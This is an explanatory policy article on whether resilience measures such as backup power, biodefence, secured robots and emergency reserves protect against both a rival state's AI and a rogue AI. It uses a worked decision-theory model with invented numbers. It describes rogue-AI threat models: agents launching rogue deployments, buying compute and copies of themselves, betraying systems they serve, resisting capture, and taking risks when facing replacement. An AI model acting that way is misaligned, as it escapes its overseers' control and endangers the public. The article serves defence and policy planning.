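# Resilience against a rival's AI as a hedge against misaligned or rogue AI

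## The claim and where it came from

Resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In AI policy, it covers measures a country takes outside the AI models themselves, such as better-protected power grids, early warning of epidemics, and tools that help people check what they read. One argument for these measures is based on competition between states. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a central part of how a country competes in AI. Another argument is that the same measures would protect people from an AI system that nobody controls, so a government can fund them without first deciding which danger it believes in.

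Suppose a cyberattack takes down a regional power grid, and for the first few days nobody can establish whether a hostile state ordered it or an AI system is acting on no one's orders. The right government response depends heavily on who attacked. In either case, though, a hospital with its own generator keeps its wards running, and engineers who can still work the switches by hand can start restoring supply. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), a set of crisis exercises at the American research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues found that backup systems were among the things participants wanted most.

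### The attackers

A rival's AI is AI that a hostile state uses and directs. Because that state gives the orders, other governments can bargain with it or deter it.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a small example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

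The coin agent was harmless, and its trainers could switch it off. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside anyone's control. Loss of control is the broader situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A no-regrets policy is attractive largely because of this disagreement, since it is worth adopting whichever of the disputed threats turns out to be real.

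The two kinds of attacker can overlap. A state could lose control of a system it built to use against its enemies, and Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could also deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. To operators in the darkened control room, all of these may look alike. If a government can establish who or what carried out an attack, which is called attribution, it knows whether there is anyone to threaten or negotiate with. It also knows whether to attempt containment, which means cutting a rogue AI off from the computers, networks and power it needs.

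### Defensive acceleration

*My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made an influential case for building defences that work whoever the attacker is. Buterin was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology. He agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed speeding up the technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin acknowledged that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had already written about the core idea as "differential technology development".

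His examples fall into three families, which cover most of what people now propose under the name of resilience.

Infrastructure defences keep power, water, communications and computing running. Buterin thought resilient infrastructure was the most underrated large-scale physical defence, a category that also includes anti-missile systems, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. In computing, much of the work is hardening, which means changing a system in advance so that attacks fail or do less damage. For instance, a separate security chip in a phone can stay protected after an attacker has broken into the rest of the device.

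Biodefence is protection against disease, whether natural or deliberate. Testing wastewater for pathogens, for example, can reveal an outbreak early. Buterin wanted a system that could provide targeted vaccines or other preventive treatments worldwide within a month of a pandemic's start, with filtered indoor air slowing the spread in the meantime.

Epistemic safeguards protect the ability of people and institutions to form accurate beliefs and decide for themselves. Buterin's favourite was Community Notes, the feature on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes approved by users across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular. He distinguished these safeguards from ordinary computer security by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Agreement is much easier when a thief breaks into a digital wallet than when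 someone publishes a misleading post.

Buterin's essay also had a political purpose. He distrusted plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power", and thought there would be less need for such plans if defence were easier. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped a decentralised democracy survive among stronger neighbours.

Two remarks in the essay come close to the resilience claim. Buterin wrote that his philosophy would apply well even if worries about AI risk proved largely unfounded, which is a no-regrets argument. He also worried that no one could trace an engineered plague to its maker. If he was right, threats of retaliation offer little protection against such a plague, and defences that work regardless of its origin become more valuable. A sequel, *d/acc* (2025), considered the two threats together and aimed for technology that keeps people safe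 without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

Buterin left open who would pay. Two days after the first essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) noted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay did not specify how markets would have to change to produce the right technologies. Nielsen also noted that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply. Cleaner air in every public building has no obvious buyer, unlike the generator in the hospital.

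### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues developed the idea more systematically. They described a chain of five steps by which an AI system does damage: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Most proposals for managing advanced AI's risks act on the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the other three.

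- Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely.
- Defence makes the initial harm less likely, or smaller, once the harmful use has begun.
- Remedy limits the wider impact after the initial harm.

For an attack on a power grid, avoidance includes better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them. Defence includes software that finds and repairs security flaws, and networks through which companies warn one another. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues could draw on a precedent, since state-level attackers had already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI.

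Deterrence by denial, a term from military strategy, is a form of avoidance, because an attacker has less reason to make an attack that will gain little. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens the attacker with a penalty, and it works only on an attacker that the defender can identify and hurt.

Bernardi and colleagues argued that stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading gets harder as AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run because its parameters are public. Bernardi and colleagues compared their proposal to climate policy, which both cuts emissions and builds flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced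 AI*, a companion essay by Bernardi, added the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970, partly because of seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

It is encouraging that societies adapted to cars, but doing so took decades, and Bernardi and colleagues themselves warned that AI might raise problems faster than institutions can deal with them.

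The framework transfers only partly to an AI that no one controls. Its third step is "use", but according to a footnote, some cases of lost control need not involve a user. In those cases, criminal penalties, which count as avoidance, have nobody to deter. In the paper's worked example of lost control, companies, governments and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems because these seem more efficient, until people can no longer oversee what the systems decide. This is quite different from a rogue AI attacking a grid, where backup generators could help. The suggested measures are limits on automation in high-stakes roles, rules that require human oversight, and powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker, much as competition authorities break up a company.

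Bengio and colleagues call this slow version "passive" loss of control and distinguish it from the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. The claim that the same defences protect against both a rival's AI and a rogue AI is only plausible for the active kind. A few measures, such as keeping staff able to run things by hand, may also help against the passive kind.

### What the International AI Safety Report adds

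By February 2026 resilience had its own chapter in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues present it as an extra layer of protection for when safeguards on the models fail, and sort measures by what they do before, during and after a shock. A selection of their examples:

| Danger | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor login; regular checks for weaknesses | Isolating infected systems while backups carry on critical work | Rebuilding from offline copies | Incident reporting |
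| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders | Early detection; quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines and equipment | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Synthetic media and manipulation | Media literacy; disclosure of AI-made content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability |

The table has no row for loss of control. The closest entry, listed among measures that protect against many dangers, is for designs that keep people involved so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails, whether because of an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. This is the power-grid argument in brief, but the chapter does not develop it.

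Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against dangers from AI. The examples in the table come from older risks unrelated to AI. Defences can also depend on one another in ways that planners miss. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

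No one has a good way to tell when a country is resilient enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring three things: the conditions that expose a society to harm, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt in the longer term. They tested this on Australia using public data and found some apparent gaps, such as in medical stockpiles. But with no agreed target and no scores for other countries, they could not say whether Australia's overall level was adequate. Their trial covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control.

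Funding is also small by the industry's standards. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience. Much as Nielsen does, Bengio and colleagues attribute the underinvestment to benefits spread so widely that no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for them.

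### The claim in two parts

People who argue for resilience on these grounds are making two claims, and the evidence for one does not settle the other.

The first is that the defences are shared, meaning that they reduce the harm from both a rival's AI and a rogue AI. Whether a measure is shared depends on what each attacker would do and what would stop it. The generator looks like an easy case, but only while its fuel lasts and the attacker has not also reached the generator.

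The second claim is that this shared benefit makes resilience the most robust policy available, the one that works best across all the threats in dispute. This is a much stronger claim than calling resilience a no-regrets policy, which only has to be worth the money and effort it takes. The most robust policy has to do better than everything else a government could do with the same money and political effort, including rules that slow the development of dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues do not make this claim, since their report recommends no particular policies, and Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models.

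Buterin, too, has proposed measures beyond defence. In *d/acc* he wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that there may be no time to build all these defences if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, another three. In that case, governments must slow the dangerous work as well. His first proposal was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he favoured having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

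## The case for preparing before knowing who will attack

Climate planners dealt with a version of this problem before AI policymakers did. A coastal town has to decide how high to build its sea wall without knowing how far the sea will rise, and some of its councillors may doubt that the climate is changing at all. Planners therefore look for measures that would be worthwhile whatever happens to the climate. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, mentions repairing leaky water pipes, which saves water every year and also helps in a drought.

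Definitions of "no regrets" vary in strictness. The World Bank's definition, quoted by the conservation organisation IUCN (2022), requires a measure to be justified in every plausible future, including one with no man-made climate change. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, has a looser category for options that bring net benefits under present climate change and across a range of future scenarios.

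Under the World Bank's definition, a defence against AI attacks would have to be worth building even if no attack ever came. Advocates of resilience usually make a weaker claim, because they assume that one of the two threats, a rival's AI or a misaligned or rogue AI, is real.

### A simple model

Suppose an attack comes with probability *p* over some planning period, and would cause a loss *L* if nobody had prepared. A defence costs *C*. It cuts the loss by a fraction *a* if the attacker is a state and by a fraction *b* if the attacker is a rogue AI. Its expected net benefit is *pLa* − *C* if the threat is a state, and *pLb* − *C* if the threat is a rogue AI. A government that puts probability *q* on the threat being a state can combine these into one average:

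*pL* × (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*) − *C*

There are at least three ways to judge a policy with these quantities.

- **Worth its cost in every case.** Both *pLa* and *pLb* must be at least as large as *C*. This is the no-regrets standard. Several policies can pass it at once, and it does not rank them.
- **Best on average.** The government picks the policy with the highest expected net benefit, for which it needs some idea of *q*.
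- **Smallest maximum regret.** Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given case and what the best available policy would have achieved in that case. The government finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which that figure is smallest.

The economist Charles Manski favours the last of these, minimax regret, when a planner has no credible probabilities. Manski (2025) explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every case. He contrasts this with the maximin rule, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, whether or not anything could have improved those outcomes.

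### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. The chance of an attack is 10 per cent, the loss is 100, and every policy costs 1. Without any defence, the expected loss is 10.

The shared defence, which might be backup power for hospitals, has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. It saves 3 if the threat is a state and 1 if it is a rogue AI, so the net benefit after subtracting its cost of 1 is 2 or 0. The government could instead buy one of two specialised defences. The first, perhaps a programme to deter the hostile state, cuts the loss by 0.6 only if the threat is that state. The second, perhaps equipment for containment, cuts it by 0.6 only if the threat is a rogue AI. The government could also split its money equally between the two specialised defences. If half the money buys half the effect, this cuts the loss by 0.3 in either case.

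| Policy | Net benefit if the threat is a state | Net benefit if the threat is a rogue AI | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shared defence | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| State-only defence | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Rogue-AI-only defence | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Half on each specialised defence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The shared defence narrowly passes the no-regrets standard, while each specialised defence fails it when bought alone. The split also passes. It ties with the shared defence if the threat is a state and scores 2 higher if the threat is a rogue AI, so a policy that helps against both threats isn't necessarily the best one.

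The shared defence doesn't have the highest average either, whatever the value of *q*. If the two threats are equally likely, it averages 1, while the split defence and both specialised defences each average 2. If the government is 80 per cent sure that the threat is a state, the shared defence averages 1.6 and the state-only defence 3.8.

The regret column can be read as how much a person gives up by accepting each policy. Under the split, a minister who is certain that rogue AI is a fantasy gives up 3, and so does a colleague who is certain that it is the only real danger. Under the shared defence, the first minister gives up 3 and the second gives up 5.

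The shared defence loses because the government could buy the same protection separately for less. A cut of 0.3 against a state is half of what the state-only defence provides, so it would cost 0.5. A cut of 0.1 against a rogue AI would cost about 0.17. Together they would cost 0.67, while the shared defence costs 1. At these prices, a shared defence beats every possible split only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 0.6.

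Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, found a similar rule in a more elaborate model. The defender can buy protection against terrorism, against natural disasters, or against both, and the terrorist chooses how hard to attack. When joint protection is cheap, the defender buys only that. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever specialised protection is more cost-effective. Once a unit of joint protection costs more than a unit of each specialised kind combined, the defender stops buying it.

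### Why splitting helps, and what it costs

The split works for the same reason that investors hold both stocks and bonds. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone left untreated. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which one, and that taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, but if it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive.

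Manski thinks a reasonable person could justify either choice, and the same is true of the defence budget. Splitting the budget guarantees that half of it goes on defending against the wrong attacker, and a government willing to gamble could net 5 instead of 2.

Splitting also helps if there is time to learn. When x-pox arrives in waves, doctors can see which half of the first wave survives and treat the next wave accordingly. Similarly, a government can move money towards the defences that perform well in tests, although it may not learn who the attacker is until after the attack.

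The split need not be equal. In Manski's formula, each defence's share depends on how much the government could lose by wrongly choosing the other one. In the example, choosing the wrong specialised defence leaves the government 6 worse off either way (the difference between netting 5 and losing 1), so each gets half. If the rogue-AI defence cut the loss by only 0.4, the government would lose at most 4 by neglecting it, and its share would fall to 4/(6 + 4), or 40 per cent.

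### What would reverse the result

The shared defence might work better against a rogue AI than it does in the example. If *b* were 0.5, it would net 4 against a rogue AI and still net 2 against a state. It would then have the best average of any policy if the government put the chance of a state attacker between 25 and 62.5 per cent. Its maximum regret would only equal the split's, at 3, because it would still net 3 less than the state-only defence against a state. If *a* and *b* were both 0.4, it would net 3 whoever attacked and have a maximum regret of 2, which is better than the split on every count.

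Fixed costs could also make splitting wasteful. Suppose each specialised defence needs 0.4 of the budget for laboratories and trained staff before it protects anyone. Half the budget then leaves only 0.1 for protection. If that buys a cut of 0.1, the split nets 0 in both cases, and the shared defence is at least as good against a rogue AI and better against a state. Manski (2008) notes in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that when the best policy is unknown, minimax regret always recommends a split unless there are large fixed costs or ethical objections to treating people differently.

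Costs can also make splitting even better than the table suggests, if the first half of the money buys more than half of the effect. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) assumes that each extra unit of defence spending achieves less than the one before, but acknowledges that some defences need a minimum investment before they do much good.

Specialised defences may also fail outright. A threat of retaliation might not deter the state, and containment equipment might not work against a capable AI. Suppose each specialised defence has a 50 per cent chance of being useless. The split's expected net benefit then falls from 2 to 0.5, and the shared defence has the best average whenever the chance of a state attacker is above 40 per cent. The split is also no longer a no-regrets policy, since the government loses its outlay of 1 if the defence it needed fails. It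 still has the smallest maximum regret, however, because the specialised defence might have worked, and the shared defence would then leave the government 5 short of the best possible result against a rogue AI. The best policy therefore depends on whether the government judges by average benefit or by maximum regret.

Counting the benefits of resilience in ordinary disasters is the most promising way to strengthen the case for it. Hospital generators, for example, run during storms as well as cyberattacks. If these everyday benefits are worth 3, the shared defence nets 5 against a state and 3 against a rogue AI. Its maximum regret falls to 2, and it has the best average unless the government thinks the threat is more than 75 per cent likely to be a rogue AI. It also nets 2 if no attacker appears, so it now meets the World Bank's strict definition. Specialised defences can have everyday uses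 too, and a fair comparison has to include them.

Everyday benefits can come with side effects that planners overlook. Nature Climate Change's *Adaptation Policy* (2015) summarises a survey by Lisa Dilling and colleagues of more than 150 publications on climate adaptation, which found that measures described as no-regrets sometimes made communities more vulnerable. Flood defences led more people to live on flood plains, where a breach could be catastrophic. In Ghana, workers supplemented threatened farming and fishing incomes by producing charcoal, which damaged the forest and put their communities at greater risk later. In the model, harms like these reduce *a* and *b* or add to *C*, which could easily turn a marginal policy into a bad one.

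### Deciding with ranges

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The 10 per cent in the example is invented, and experts disagree too much about loss of control to supply a better figure. On this view, any policy that depends on the value of *q* is based on a guess.

Part of the argument holds even if the probabilities are completely unknown. The split costs the same as the shared defence and reduces the loss by at least as much whoever attacks, so it does at least as well for any values of *p*, *q* and *L*.

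Other conclusions require only a range of probabilities. With a loss of 100, the split is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 3.3 per cent, so a government that knows only that the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent knows enough to justify it. The same range does not settle whether the shared defence is worthwhile, because against a rogue AI it breaks even only if the chance is at least 10 per cent. If the government puts the probability that the threat is a state between 60 and 90 per cent, the state-only defence has the best average result throughout that range. If the range is 30 to 70 per cent, no single policy has the best average result throughout, and the government needs another standard for choosing.

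Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making around 2000 as a method for making decisions under uncertainty. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which each policy fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best policy for it. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says that the method aims for better decisions rather than better predictions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it outside climate policy, to choosing which mix of munitions to buy.

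*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Robalino and Lempert set plausible ranges for the model's inputs, had a computer pick out 1,611 combinations to represent the possible futures, and measured each policy's regret across a simplified set of these. Taxes with subsidies did better than taxes alone if there was at least a moderate chance of serious climate damage and of markets adopting new technology slowly, so people could use the result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

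Choosing by regret need not be expensive. Estevez, Feke and colleagues (2026) compared it with simple cost-minimising in a model of the world's coasts, in *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty*. Choosing by regret led to about the same total spending on adaptation, but 3 to 50 per cent less flood damage. However, the simulation assumed governments would act immediately, and coastal planners have far better data than anyone has on rogue AI.

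Mogensen and Thorstad point out several weaknesses in the RAND approach, some of which appear in the example. Robust decision-making usually means looking for a policy that does well enough in many futures. If "well enough" means not losing money, the shared defence qualifies, even though the split never does worse and sometimes does better. As a simple repair, they suggest treating "well enough" as a minimum and then ruling out any policy that another one beats in this way.

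Regret also depends on which policies the government compares. If it compares only the shared defence and doing nothing, the shared defence has zero regret. An advocate can make almost any defence look robust by leaving out the best alternatives.

Regret is also an awkward measure of catastrophe, because if a rogue AI were going to destroy civilisation whatever anyone did, every policy would have zero regret. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that where catastrophe is possible, planners should use a fixed threshold for what counts as acceptable. The example also assumes a loss of 100 from either attacker. If a rogue AI would instead cause a loss of 1,000, then under Manski's formula about 91 per cent of the money would go to the defence against it. Minimax regret does not need probabilities, but its result depends heavily on how bad people think the worst case could be, which people who disagree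 about extinction will not agree on.

Another problem is that *p*, *a* and *b* can change once a defence is in place. Zhuang and Bier showed that extra defence can lead an attacker to give up, because attacking has become less profitable, or to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. A storm does not react to defences, but a hostile state might react in either way, and so might a rogue AI that can plan. Zhuang and Bier offered their model for qualitative insight only, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

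Measuring *a* and *b* is hard even when the attacker does not change. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their resilience framework on Australia, they could not find a cybersecurity index with usable underlying data, and researchers have not agreed on how to weight the many factors that make a society resilient. Suppose a shared defence can only be estimated to have *a* between 0.2 and 0.4 and *b* between 0 and 0.3. Their sum could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, with most of the uncertainty coming from *b*, so we could not tell whether the defence exceeds the 0.6 it needs to beat a split.

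## Which defences work against both kinds of attacker

A defence's effect against a rogue AI, *b*, is hard to estimate because governments have long experience of hostile states but very little of rogue AI. The obvious approach is to take a defence that works against a state and ask whether anything about a rogue AI would make it fail. The answer depends mainly on where the attacker starts, whether threats deter it, what it needs and what it wants.

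### How the attackers differ

A hostile state usually starts outside the systems it attacks. To attack a power company, for example, it has to break into the network, recruit an employee, or sell the company a product with a hidden flaw. A misaligned AI may already be inside, because it runs on its developer's own systems or because the power company bought it to do a job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that AI agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. The agents' motive could be as mundane as getting more computing power for a task, since that helps with most problems. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that training encourages models to use whatever means they can find to convince people that they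 have solved a problem.

Whether a rogue AI counts as an insider also depends on whose systems it reaches. If it escapes from a laboratory in one country and attacks a hospital in another, it is an outsider to the hospital, much like a state's hackers. The hospital's passwords and software updates protect against both, but they protect far less against an AI that the hospital has given a login.

Retaliation is a bigger difference. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model of war to explain why states usually settle their disputes. Two sides want the same pot of resources, worth 1. A war destroys a share *d* of the pot, and one side wins the rest with probability *p*, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side. If the odds are even and the war destroys a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. The total is only 0.8, so some division of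 the full pot would leave both sides better off than a war.

Goldstein argues that this reasoning could fail between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The two sides might disagree widely about *p*, since no such war has happened. A deal might not hold either, because humans would expect the AI's chances to improve as its abilities grew. Humans would also have little to threaten. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to lose, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill the defender's own people. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems something to lose, such as property rights or even a territory.

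Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Suppose stronger defences cut an AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, so that fighting is now worth 0.24 to it. If peace is worth 0.3 to the AI, it would have attacked before but would not attack now. This works only if the AI has something to gain from peace. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a system that knows its developer will soon replace it may take large risks. Peace is worth almost nothing to such a system, so it would attack at either probability.

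A rogue AI also needs computers, electricity and, for now, people to maintain both, whereas a state already has the laboratories, agents and territory it needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper by Arbel and colleagues, points out that an AI agent with more computing can run more copies of itself, with more memory and more steps of reasoning, and that an agent without any computing stops. Restricting computing therefore gives the defender a means of control it lacks against a state. But cutting off networks or power could also disrupt hospitals and food suppliers, which depend on them too.

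A state at war usually wants territory, concessions or some other advantage, and eventually wants the war to end. Nobody knows what a rogue AI would want, but it could pursue almost any goal better if it kept running, so it would have some reason to keep the power grid working, at least until it could maintain its own machines. If so, a hospital's generator may be more useful when people cut the power themselves to stop the AI than when the AI attacks the grid.

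### Six attack paths

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on research at RAND, presents the strongest form of the case for shared defences. It argues that if defenders could stop a highly capable AI when it tries to do harm, the same measures would protect people from misaligned AI, hostile states and companies trying to seize power. How far this holds depends on the type of attack.

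In the table, "full" means a defence built against a rival's AI should work about as well against a rogue AI that attacks in the same way. "Partial" means the defence loses some of its value, and "none" means it loses nearly all of it. The verdicts are judgements based on the differences above, because few measurements exist.

| Attack path | Carry-over | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion into infrastructure | Full | Repaired software and offline backups work against any outside intruder. |
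| Pathogens | Full | Early detection, clean air and vaccines act on the disease, whoever released it. |
| Persuasion | Partial | Exposing foreign propaganda does little about an AI assistant that people chose and trust. |
| Hijacked robots and vehicles | Full | Strict limits on who can command or update a machine keep out any hijacker. |
| Acquiring money and computing by legal means | None | An AI that pays for its servers does not have to break into anything. |
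| Betrayal by AI already in use | Partial | A ban on foreign suppliers misses a domestic AI, but tight permissions limit the damage it can do. |

The two attacks could differ in severity even if the same defences work fully against both. A state that releases a pathogen risks infecting its own population, while a rogue AI may have nobody it needs to protect. But a rogue AI without a laboratory would have to get materials from someone else, so checks on suppliers may stop it more often than they stop a state.

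Securing robots is the clearest example of a defence that works against both kinds of attacker. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), names both a hostile state and a rogue AI as attackers that might exploit a flaw common to many robots. In its worst case, hijacked vehicles and drones carry out a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of American container shipping. The paper suggests letting robots receive software updates only while wired to an authorised charging station, and giving human controllers an encrypted channel for steering or stopping a machine. Such a channel needs strong protection, because anyone who captured it could command the whole fleet.

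Vermeer and colleagues also recommend building robots with no more strength, speed or computing power than the job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. But the features that make robots dangerous also make them useful, and the researchers found few if any "no regrets" bans on combinations of features.

Buying humanoid robots from domestic manufacturers protects mainly against a rival. Chinese companies are among the leaders in these robots, and a dominant Chinese supplier's robots could give China a way to spy on or sabotage the countries that bought them. Buying domestically would reduce that danger, but a rogue AI could hijack a badly secured American robot just as well as a Chinese one.

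#### Attacks that need no break-in

Defences against intruders are of little use when the AI is a paying customer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that could earn money and spend it on computing, tools and copies of themselves. Such an agent could keep running after its human operator lost interest or disappeared. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how AI agents might sign contracts to buy data and sue for a refund if the data never arrives.

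Sanctions and export controls are the nearest equivalents among defences against states, but they depend on links to a hostile government, which a rogue AI may not have. Legal scholars have proposed measures that fit the problem better. Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify the people behind each AI agent so it can hold them responsible, and argue that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does. For an AI that nobody can trace to an owner, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) proposes giving ownership to the first person to access and take custody of it. If owning the AI would cost more than it was worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. This proposal seems better suited to an ownerless shopping assistant than to an AI that can resist capture.

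Betrayal by an AI already in use is harder to classify, because it depends on what people have allowed the AI to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into military, government and infrastructure work, with more access and less supervision. They think this will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then set off a disaster.

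Their main remedy is to give each system only the access and permissions its task requires. For example, an AI that schedules repairs for a power company could be allowed to read fault reports but not to switch off a substation. This also protects against a rival, because a state that hijacked the scheduling system would gain only those permissions. But keeping out the rival's products does not limit the company's own AI. For this attack path, then, defences designed for a rogue AI work better against a state than defences designed for a state work against a rogue AI.

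### Being able to afford a shutdown

Gruetzemacher distinguishes a loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse from one that is impossible to reverse, and proposes a form of resilience for each. If reversal is impossible, no emergency plan will help, so people have to prevent the loss of control. If reversal is extremely costly, they need a plan and the means to bear the cost.

In one form of defence, experts would list the conditions under which people could never regain control, then look for ways to rule them out. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, autonomous robots would stop working without regular authorisation from infrastructure that humans control, and the hardware would enforce this so that no software could override it. In another, large power plants would keep a physical emergency shutdown that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting them would take more than one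 authorised person.

Gruetzemacher draws on RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, which looks for mathematical and physical limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. People disagree about how much protection such limits would give. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would have to keep revising the list, that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work, and that many measures might have little effect unless countries adopted them worldwide.

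Only some of these measures work against both kinds of attacker. Hardware checks against a rogue AI would also stop a rival from taking over a fleet of robots. An emergency switch at a power plant is meant for cutting off an AI. It offers little protection from a state that wants to shut the plant down, and a saboteur might even use it to do so.

The other form of resilience lets society withstand shutting down its own networks or power. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 can include closing whole regions of a cloud computing service or cutting parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. He expects it to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Leaders should order it only if the AI threatens even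 greater harm, and they may be unwilling to do so even then.

Stocks of food, medicine and fuel could let a government order a shutdown earlier in an unexplained attack, because they reduce the harm the shutdown does. As an invented example, suppose a rogue AI would cause a loss of 1,000, and a shutdown would certainly prevent this but cause a loss of 400. Leaders who want the smallest expected loss would order the shutdown only if they thought there was more than a 40 per cent chance that a rogue AI was responsible for the attack. If reserves cut the shutdown's damage to 100, these leaders would act at anything above 10 per cent, a level of suspicion they might reach days earlier.

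The reserves that sustain a country during a rival's attack would also help it withstand the disruption of containing a rogue AI, so they are useful even if that AI never attacks the grid. This connects the two threats more closely than anything in the table. In the earlier model, the reserves raise *b* at no extra cost. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown could itself deter an AI from trying to take control.

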